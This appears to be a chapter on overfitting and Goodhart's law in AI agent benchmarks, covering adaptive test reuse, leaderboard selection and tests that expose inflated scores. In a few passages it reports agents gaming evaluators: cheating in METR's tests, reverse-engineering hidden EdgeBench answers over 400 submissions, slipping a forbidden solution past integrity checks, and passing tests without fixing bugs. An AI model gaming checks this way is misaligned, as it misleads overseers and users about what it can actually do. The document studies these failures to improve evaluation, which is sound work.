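Suppose a developer is improving a bug-repair agent and checks every change against the same 100 tasks. The score can rise in five ways that don't help the agent's users.

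| Where the overfitting sits | What raises the score | Where the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated test items | Instructions that happen to suit these 100 bugs | On new bugs of the same kind |
| Fixed task distribution | Habits that suit small Python repairs | On larger changes or other languages |
| Scoring rule | More varied attempts, if only the best one counts | When every attempt counts |
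| The oracle's blind spots | Patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug | Under better tests |
| After the evaluation horizon | Quick patches that make the code harder to change | In the project's later maintenance |

Replacing the 100 bugs with new ones affects only the first of these. New bugs collected in the same way will still be small Python repairs with the same kind of tests and the same scoring rule and end point. An agent that scores equally well on the old and new bugs can therefore still be overfitted.

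A program can be overfitted to the distribution of test items even if every item is new. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of a program that has to keep a helicopter hovering in an unknown wind. If every trial uses the same wind, the designer can tune the program to it. They recommend drawing a new wind for each trial from a range. But the range is only the evaluator's guess about real weather, and a designer who knows the range can build a program that works well inside it and badly outside it.

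One remedy Whiteson and colleagues suggest is to keep the range secret and give designers only a few sample winds, which requires a trusted third party to run the tests. They thought this was feasible for a single competition but probably not for comparing programs over many years, because the range would have to stay secret the whole time.

Overfitting beyond the horizon is the hardest of the five to notice because the evaluation stops before any harm appears. Suppose one agent fixes a fault by changing a function that five parts of a program share, and another pastes a separate fix into each part. Both patches pass the tests, but the next developer who changes this behaviour has to edit one place in the first program and five in the second. If the second agent is slightly cheaper or passes slightly more tests, a developer who looks only at the score will choose it.

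### Goodhart's law

These problems are instances of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, from social science, similarly holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

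*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

**Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some random noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. Suppose agents' true success rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of 100 tasks adds random error of 5 points. The best estimate for an agent that scores 60% is then

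50 + 10 × 3²/(3² + 5²) = 52.6%.

With 400 tasks, the random error is 2.5 points and the estimate rises to 55.9%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, because the agent with the highest score is still the best choice if all the agents took the same test, although its score probably overstates its ability.

**Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. When an agent is asked to speed up a program, a twofold speedup is probably a real improvement, but a 10,000-fold speedup may mean the program has stopped doing the work. Dong and colleagues caught their two cheating runs this way.

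Overfitting is **causal** when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Well-informed answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a model that learns to predict quality may use length as a sign of it. An agent trained against this model will write longer answers that are no more informative.

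In the **adversarial** case, someone with a different goal responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a developer who needs first place for a product launch benefits from the rank itself. The agent can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says this was unlikely to appear in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their evaluators, and warns that its findings might not hold for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests that some models are now strong enough to do so.

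Some of the four variants are more useful as categories than others. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is very broad and that the regressional variant is not what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. Goodhart was describing a relationship that changes under pressure, but with regressional error the relationship stays the same and people read too much into a high score. The difference matters to evaluators because more tasks or a second test will reduce random error but do little about a developer or agent that is exploiting a fault in the oracle.

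Optimizing a faulty measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proved that which form applies depends on how often the measure differs very widely from the goal. If the gaps are always small, the top-scoring agent cannot be much worse than it looks. If a few worthless patches get enormous scores, a long enough search will find them and select them over good ones. The cap on the log-ratio score limits this danger.

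### The best of 20 equal agents

Selection alone can produce a misleading score, without any fault in the tasks or the oracle. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, its score on 100 tasks has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

A developer now makes 20 variants of this agent, none better than the original, and tests each on a separate set of 100 tasks. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 59%, 9 points above its true level. On a new test, it will score about 50%.

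| Equally good variants | Best score above true level, 100 tasks | Best score above true level, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

Most of the effect comes from the first few variants, but the total effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. If a rival tests an agent once and its true pass rate is 55%, the developer with 20 variants will still rank higher about three times in four.

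Real variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score usually brings some real improvement. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 variants have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will be about 10.9 points above the average, but the variant that achieved it will be only about 2.9 points better than average. The developer is right to choose that variant but shouldn't advertise its score, which is about 8 points too high.

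The effect also shrinks if all the variants take the same test and tend to pass the same tasks. Their scores then rise and fall together, so they differ less by luck. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the best score among 20 variants is only about 4.7 points too high.

Researchers can select tasks as well as agents. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on programs that learn to act as a team. Many used the game StarCraft, which offers 23 maps for such tests, but researchers had no agreed set of maps and often reported only a few. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data for 14 of the maps, a method named QMIX beat one named VDN. They then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection. On those six, neither method performed better, and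 VDN learned faster.

Gorsane and colleagues chose the six maps to demonstrate the danger, so their result does not mean the original ranking was wrong. But there are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, so a researcher who looks at the results first has many chances to find a favourable set, perhaps without meaning to.

### Using the same test again and again

The calculation for 20 variants assumes that the developer makes them all in advance. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, so every new variant contains some information about the test. This process, called adaptive reuse, can cause much more overfitting.

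If a developer makes *k* variants in advance and tests them on *n* items, the largest error among the scores is roughly √(ln *k*/*n*). If the developer instead sees each variant's exact score and uses it to design the next, the error can grow to roughly √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 variants and 10,000 items, the two formulas give about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. The second figure is a worst case, in which the developer exploits the scores as fully as possible.

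Two methods from 2015 reduce this risk by revealing less about the test. Blum and Hardt proposed one of them in *The Ladder*, for competitions with a public leaderboard:

1. The leaderboard stores the best score so far and fixes a minimum step, such as 1 point.
2. If a new submission beats the stored score by more than the step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
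3. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose the best score on a leaderboard is 70%, and the published score can only rise in whole steps of 1 point. A developer whose submission gets 70.4% learns only that it has not made enough progress, while a submission that gets 71.6% raises the published score to 72%. Small differences are mostly luck, so hiding them removes the information that a developer could overfit to. With 1-point steps, the published score can change at most 100 times.

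Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays within about (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true one, again ignoring constants. This limit depends much more on the size of the test than on the number of submissions, which appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 submissions, the formula gives about 12 points for 10,000 items and 30 points for 500. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified, although the method might work better in practice. The Ladder also cannot rank agents less than a step apart, which includes most neighbours on that leaderboard.

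Dwork, Feldman and colleagues described the other method in *The reusable holdout*. An analyst works freely with one set of data, and only a program can access a second set, the holdout. To check a result, the analyst has the program compute it on both sets. If the two values are close, the program returns the value from the analyst's own data, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added, and counts this answer toward a fixed limit. The analyst can make a great many checks, as long as few of them uncover overfitting.

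Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout both to choose variables and to check the final result appeared to reach about 63% accuracy. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

Both methods protect only the individual test items. If the tests accept worthless patches, the Ladder's published score will accurately estimate how often the agent's patches pass the tests, including the worthless ones.

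### Years of reuse with little overfitting

The two best-known studies of what happens when researchers reuse one test for years found much less overfitting than the worst case allows, although the theory suggests that such reuse should cause severe overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test set, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

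The newest models lost less accuracy on the new pictures than the older ones did, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting models to the old pictures. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop on ImageNet to a bias in how the new pictures had been selected, leaving an estimated 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

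*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, teams see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle decides the final ranking on another part, which it uses only once. The two sets of scores generally agreed well, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

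One explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Their scores then move together, so luck has less effect on which model scores highest. Agents also make the same mistakes to some extent. For example, the top ten on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had different results on only a third of the tasks.

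Other conditions make overfitting more likely for agents. ImageNet's original test set has 50,000 pictures, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, an agent with a 75% success rate has a standard error of 4.6 points. Kaggle limits teams, usually to a few submissions a day, while some agents submit hundreds of answers in a single run.

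A language model may also have been trained on the solutions to public benchmark tasks, as GPT-5.2 apparently was. An agent built on it can therefore be overfitted to those tasks before its developer has seen any scores.

A picture classifier also cannot influence its evaluation, because it only receives an image and returns a label. An agent can run programs, inspect files and study the feedback it gets, so it has many more opportunities to find blind spots in the oracle. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies could not have detected this kind of overfitting, because they changed the test items but kept the same type of task, scoring rule and source of answers.

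These differences are reasons to expect more overfitting among agents, but they do not show how much there is. The older studies are still good evidence that a large test can be reused, with limited feedback, without changing how the models rank.

### Agents that learn from the judge

An agent that receives scores while it works can overfit within a single run. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks. The agent submits its work to a judge in a separate environment. The judge runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback, and the agent can then revise and resubmit.

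The developers of *EdgeBench* looked for overfitting while they were building the tasks. The table gives four cases they found.

| Task | Where the overfitting sat | Result under the judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a simulated robot to walk | Repeated test item | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 episodes |
| Predicting the flow of a fluid | Repeated test items | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best submission based on physics |
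| Playing the game NetHack | Scoring rule | 1,501 for the best submission | 484 on average over 311 submissions |
| Generating programs automatically | The oracle's blind spots | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best submission of the intended kind |

The walking robot is the simplest case. The terrain depends on a random number, and the judge originally used the same number every time, so the agent produced a controller for one course. The controller scored 301.5 on that course, but the score was almost useless as a measure of whether the robot could walk.

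In the fluid task, the judge's feedback was so detailed that an agent worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions and got a perfect score without a model of the fluid. In the program-generation task, an agent got a forbidden type of solution past the integrity checks.

The NetHack result is closer to the best-of-20 example. The agent made its play more variable because only its best result would count, and this improved its chance of a very lucky game. The gap between its best score of 1,501 and its average of 484 probably exaggerates the effect, because the average may include early attempts that really were worse.

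None of these cases is an official result. The developers revised or dropped the affected tasks, reduced the feedback, limited the number of submissions and began to test on several hidden random numbers in tasks where luck plays a part. The cases show that current agents can overfit in these ways, but not how often they do, since the developers were looking for faults and reported the ones they found. *EdgeBench* still plots each run's best score so far, so some of the improvement over time on games of chance could be luck, though averaging each submission over several hidden random numbers reduces this problem.

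### What access to the evaluator adds

*EdgeBench* found individual cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of systems in which agents write a program, receive a score for it, and use the score to write a better one. The agents could read the evaluator's source code in only one of the two settings.

The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The original evaluator used five fixed signals. After each run, Ai and colleagues tested the final program on two sets that the agents had never seen, one with 25 new signals of the same five types and another with 20 signals from ten types, with different lengths and kinds of noise. They tested three systems, with three runs in each setting: CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and their own EvoTrias.

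| System | Evaluator code | Original signals | New signals, same types | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

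Access to the code raised the average score by 0.093 on the original signals, by 0.052 on new signals of the same types and by 0.009 on shifted signals. This suggests that roughly a little under half of the gain on the original signals came from fitting those five signals themselves, a similar share came from fitting their five types, and about a tenth carried over to different conditions. The division is uncertain because the three sets may not be equally sensitive to improvements.

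The code of one CORAL program is consistent with this. The program identified which of the five types a signal belonged to and used a separate procedure for each type. According to comments in the code, an agent had tuned these procedures to the evaluator's fixed signals. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones. A program that EvoTrias wrote without access used one procedure for every signal and scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the shifted ones.

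Access to the code also changed the order of the two CORAL systems. Four agents beat one agent on all three sets when the code was hidden. When it was readable, the single agent scored 0.004 higher on the original signals but still lower on the other two sets. EvoTrias had the highest score on the original and shifted signals in both settings, so the overfitting did not change which system ranked first on those two sets.

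Reading the evaluator can also help an agent write a better program, because the code shows what the task is and how the score works. The single CORAL agent improved by 0.066 even on shifted signals. Part of this gain may be luck, because three of its runs on this task had a standard deviation of 0.059 in another experiment in the same paper.

On a second task, fitting 26 circles into a square, access changed the score by less than 1%. The square and the number of circles define the whole problem, so the evaluation and the target distribution are the same. An agent tailored to this task therefore cannot be overfitted in Whiteson and colleagues' sense, as long as the evaluator checks the arrangement correctly.

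The experiment is small, with one noise-removal task and three runs per setting. When agents could read the evaluator's code, the prompts also encouraged them to study it, so agents that merely have access might use it less. Ai and colleagues also stand to benefit from the result, because their system, EvoTrias, hides the evaluator. But EvoTrias itself lost accuracy on shifted signals when it could read the code, as did the four-agent version of CORAL.

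### Submitting only the best variant

A developer can also select among variants before any score is public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. Most of the models are chatbots, but developers can select variants in the same way on any leaderboard for agents.

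Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several variants of a model privately and make public only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. Their scores differed by 17 points, and several other models ranked between them.

They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and tested whether such data helps. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% arena data, its win rate on a test that resembles the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on a set of exam questions did not improve. The model has overfitted to the arena's task distribution if the goal is general ability, but not if the goal is to please the kind of people who vote there.

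LMArena, which operates the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and that LMArena's testing policy was open to every company. It argued that private tests help developers find the versions people like best. It also said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which it said prevents companies from reporting their highest test result. LMArena objected in particular to the paper's simulation of how much a company gains from choosing among variants, arguing that if the variants really differ, the best one deserves a higher score.

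Both sides are partly right, and the calculation for 20 variants helps to show where. When variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, as LMArena says. The rest is luck, which fades if the released model collects enough new votes and the old ones no longer count for much. A published score that rests mainly on the votes used to select the model will stay too high. The two identical copies differed only by luck, so LMArena's argument about real differences does not apply to them.

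New votes do not help if the variant on the leaderboard differs from the one the public can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. When LMArena added the released version, that version ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters.

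Agent developers often need no special arrangement to select in this way. When a benchmark's tasks and tests are public, a company can run as many variants as it can afford on its own computers and submit the best one. Readers see only that variant's score and cannot tell whether it came from the first attempt or the best of 20.

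## Tests that expose overfitting

An evaluator can look for overfitting by changing only one part of an evaluation and checking whether an agent's advantage remains. Different tests change different parts, so an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Fitting to the practice tasks, or to their type if the new tasks differ enough | Faults in the oracle or metric |
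| Newly written equivalents | Memorized solutions | Habits that suit only this type of task |
| Hidden seeds | Tuning to one random layout | Tuning to the range of layouts |
| Changed environment | Reliance on tools and files staying as they were | Dependence on anything the evaluator left alone |
| Second oracle | Work that exploits the first oracle's blind spots | Blind spots that both oracles share |
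| Other metrics | Tuning to the scoring rule | Faults in the tasks and verdicts |
| Agent that does nothing | Points available without doing the work | Whether any real agent earns points this way |
| Two rounds of optimization | Gains tied to the tasks used for tuning | Damage outside the tested tasks |

### Held-out tasks that match the claim

Held-out tasks are ones that neither the developers nor the agent has seen or received scores on. How much they should differ from the practice tasks depends on how general the agent is meant to be. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each held out the right kind of material for its level.

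| Intended ability | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed conditions | School mathematics | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task, changing conditions | Booking flights | Changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | New kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

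Only five of the 17 qualified, even though Kapoor and colleagues also counted benchmarks whose designers had merely announced a suitable held-out set.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next-best agent. Its developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. Testing on redesigned or unfamiliar sites would reveal this weakness, but adding more tasks on the same six sites might not. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on new sites, though they did not run that test. They also accept that the design made sense for STeP's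 developers, who wanted to automate tasks known in advance.

New questions of the same kind can be too weak a test for overfitting. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on worked solutions did worse on unseen questions than on their training questions, as models usually do, but models trained by reinforcement learning did almost equally well on both. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning models had not just memorized their training questions, but it is no evidence that they could handle a different kind of question.

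Held-out cases can also reveal how an agent went wrong. In one task from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, an agent had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the part that runs every program. *OWE-Bench* also examines the seven tasks where practice scores were the worst guide to held-out scores. In five of them, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the held-out ones.

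A program with a smaller gap between its practice and held-out scores can still be the worse program. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents tried to reduce the error of a program that processes Quran recitation data. One Codex run reached an error of 0.008 on the practice data and 0.087 on held-out data. A Claude run had a smaller gap, from 0.098 to 0.153, but its error was higher on both. The held-out result is therefore the better basis for choosing a program, and the gap is useful only for judging how far to trust practice scores. Another Codex run had a practice error of only 0.045 but a held-out error of 0.588, mostly because of mistakes about when to give no answer.

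### Newly written equivalents

If a benchmark has been public for years, an evaluator can test for overfitting by writing new tasks that resemble the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates GSM1k as strong evidence on how to measure inflated public scores.

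Some software repair benchmarks collect problems that arose after a model's training data ends, while others use tasks written from scratch. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 original tasks whose solutions no project ever merged, so no model can have learned them from the project's history. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also uses original tasks, but grades them with its own rubrics instead of a project's existing tests. This avoids some blind spots of the existing tests, but a lower score is harder to interpret because both the tasks and the grading method have changed.

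An evaluator can also test for memorization directly by asking a model to reproduce a benchmark's solutions. A match proves little on its own, since a model may write the same obvious fix without having seen it before. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites a 2025 study that accounted for this by also testing models on similar code from outside the benchmark. Frontier models reproduced SWE-bench's reference patches far more often than the comparison code.

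### When the new tasks are harder

A lower score on new tasks does not prove overfitting, because the new tasks may simply be harder. The remedy is to give both sets of tasks to someone who had no chance to fit the old ones. This can be an agent without access to them, or a group of people. In an invented example:

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed agent | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
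| Unexposed agent | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| People new to both sets | 85% | 76% | 9 points |

The new tasks cost the unexposed agent and the people about 10 points, so roughly 10 of the exposed agent's 18 points probably come from difficulty. The possible overfitting is the excess:

excess = (*E*_old − *E*_new) − (*U*_old − *U*_new) = 18 − 10 = 8 points,

where *E* is the exposed agent's score and *U* the unexposed agent's.

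This calculation assumes that both agents would have lost the same number of points without exposure. That is more plausible if they are similar in ability and design. For example, an agent that fails nearly every old task has few points to lose.

*OWE-Bench* uses existing designs as the control. In a task about a multistorey concrete building, six models lost 0.107 more reward between the practice and hidden cases than the best-known designs did (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). But about half of this difference was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so a model can lose more than a good control for reasons other than overfitting.

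### Two rounds of optimization on Terminal-Bench

The same remedy changes how to interpret an experiment in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026). The paper tests three optimizers, programs that improve an agent by trying changes to its harness. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and Meta Harness edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can change both, but rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do.

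All three started with the same agent, built on GPT-5.5. The test had two phases:

1. Each optimizer used 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Wang and colleagues then tested the results on those 12 tasks and, without further tuning, on 10 new ones.
2. Each optimizer received another 200 runs, now on all 22 tasks, followed by a final test on the same 22.

Wang and colleagues report the transfer result for all 22 tasks combined. The table gives a separate result for the new tasks, which is based on the assumption that scores on the old tasks did not change.

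| Agent | 12 old tasks | 10 new tasks | Drop | Excess over baseline | All 22, after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, never optimized | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 | – | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 35.8 | 23.3 | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.7% | 70% | −3.3 | −15.8 | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 14.2 | 1.7 | 77.3% |

The baseline had no exposure to either set of tasks and scored 12.5 points lower on the new ones, so the new tasks were probably harder. RELAI-VCL's agent lost 14 points, only 1.5 more than the baseline, so most of its drop probably doesn't reflect overfitting. GEPA's agent lost 23 points more than the baseline did and ended up below it on the new tasks.

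The scores alone are weak evidence against GEPA. Each agent attempted each of the ten new tasks twice, and GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of its 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the baseline. The standard error of the 23-point excess is about 20 points if all attempts are independent. The instructions GEPA wrote are stronger evidence. They grew from 5 lines to 103, were organized as lessons from particular tasks, and contained details that appeared to come from the 12 practice tasks.

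The second phase tests whether an optimizer can keep improving an agent without undoing earlier gains, but not whether the improvements generalize, because by then the optimizers have worked on all 22 tasks. GEPA's recovery to 72.7% could have come from learning more about individual tasks, and only a third set of tasks would show whether it did. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, which developed the winning method, so an independent repeat with more tasks would be valuable.

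### Hidden seeds

Many tests use random choices, such as the layout of a maze, and a number called a seed determines those choices. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends training an agent on a limited set of seeds and testing it on others. It also recommends doing at least five separate training runs and reporting the median result. On EdgeBench, testing with new random numbers showed that the walking controller had learned only a single course.

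A few hidden seeds may not be enough. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared a program that has memory with one that does not on unfamiliar maps. With one evaluation per training run, reliably detecting a difference of 20 percentage points took 3 runs of each program, 10 points took 11, and 5 points took 43. The test maps are also a sample. With 64 maps, estimating the difference to within 5 points would take 21 training runs for those maps alone, but 178 for unseen maps in general. Money is therefore better spent on adding maps than on adding runs.

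### Changed environments

Agents can also depend on details of their surroundings that the instructions never mention. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a test of this from three sets of command-line tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times.
2. A model looks through the attempts for unstated assumptions, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder.
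3. It breaks one assumption, for example by making the folder read-only, and leaves the instructions and the success criterion alone.
4. The software keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution fails, an adapted one passes, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once.

The table gives success rates on two of the three sets.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
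|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini falls from second to fourth on both Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2, where the Kendall correlations between the original and changed rankings are 0.62 and 0.81, respectively. On TB-Lite, the third set, all seven models keep their order even though their scores drop by 26 points on average. Most of the ranking therefore survives, and four of the six pairwise reversals involve GPT-5.4-mini.

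The fourth step keeps only changes that defeat the original solution, so the average drop doesn't measure overfitting. To find out how much of the drop came from extra difficulty, Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so the agents could usually do the changed tasks when they knew about the change. Without being told, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

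Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. The gain on changed tasks was only a fifth as large in percentage points, but both rates rose by about 56% in proportion, so whether the results suggest overfitting depends on how the gains are measured. Comparing the model with a third version, trained on tasks half of which had changed environments, avoids this problem. The third version scored 56.2% on original tasks, almost the same as the model with ordinary training, but 27.6% on changed tasks, more than twice as much. The skills from ordinary training were therefore partly specific to unchanged environments.

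### Scoring the same attempts again

An evaluator can apply a second oracle by regrading stored attempts with stricter tests or human review and comparing the results with the original grades. When maintainers reviewed SWE-bench patches for METR, they accepted far fewer than had passed the tests.

Such a drop proves that the first oracle accepts bad work, but not that anyone has fitted an agent to it, since the oracle may accept bad work from every agent equally. Comparing an agent's scores before and after tuning is more informative. If tuning raises its score by 10 points on the tests but only 1 point with reviewers, most of the improvement probably comes from exploiting the tests.

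Scoring under another metric works the same way. The evaluator can compare average scores to see whether an agent leads only when its best attempt counts. The rescoring of GSO and SWE-fficiency showed that a ranking can depend heavily on the metric even when nobody has tuned an agent to it. A change in rank alone therefore identifies only a possible problem, and it is evidence of overfitting only if there is also reason to think the developer optimized for the original metric.

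### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does no work should score zero, but it sometimes passes tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an agent that stops immediately. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. If it is, the correct action is to refuse, which leaves the records unchanged, just as doing nothing does.

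An agent that scores 50% on these airline tasks is therefore only 12 points better than one that ignores every customer. It may still have earned all its points legitimately, by checking the tickets and refusing the requests. But the do-nothing agent's score shows that the oracle gives inaction the same credit as a justified refusal, so a developer who tunes an agent to this score could end up rewarding inaction.

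In games, the corresponding test compares a trained agent with one that moves at random. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) measured the random agent's score on ProcGen, a set of video games with generated levels. One trained program scored 5.1 times as much as random play on held-out levels when it chose moves according to its learned probabilities, but scored below random play when it always made its most likely move. Without the random agent's score, researchers could have mistaken a poor way of choosing moves for a failure to generalize.

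### An audit of the CODS 2025 competition

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, a competition for agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, has published enough detail to apply several of these tests at once. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Of the 149 teams that registered, 11 received a final rank.

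The competition had two tracks. In the planning track, teams improved how the system breaks a question into steps. In the execution track, they improved how it carries out a given plan. All teams used the same model, Llama 3 70B. During the competition, teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios but never the questions. The organizers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios.

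**The formula.** Each track's score combined three parts, and the final score combined the tracks:

*C* = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × *t-match*

*F* = 0.4 × *C*(planning) + 0.6 × *C*(execution)

*T-match* measures the semantic match of the agent's output. The public score counted twice as much as the hidden one, so any overfitting to the public scenarios would have affected the final ranking.

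On the whole, the hidden scenarios test new wordings and details of familiar tasks, so they cannot support a claim about new kinds of equipment, even though the paper describes them as coming from unseen equipment classes. In the paper's own list, for example, one public question asks for all events of a certain machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks for the first week of June 2020, though other pairs differ more.

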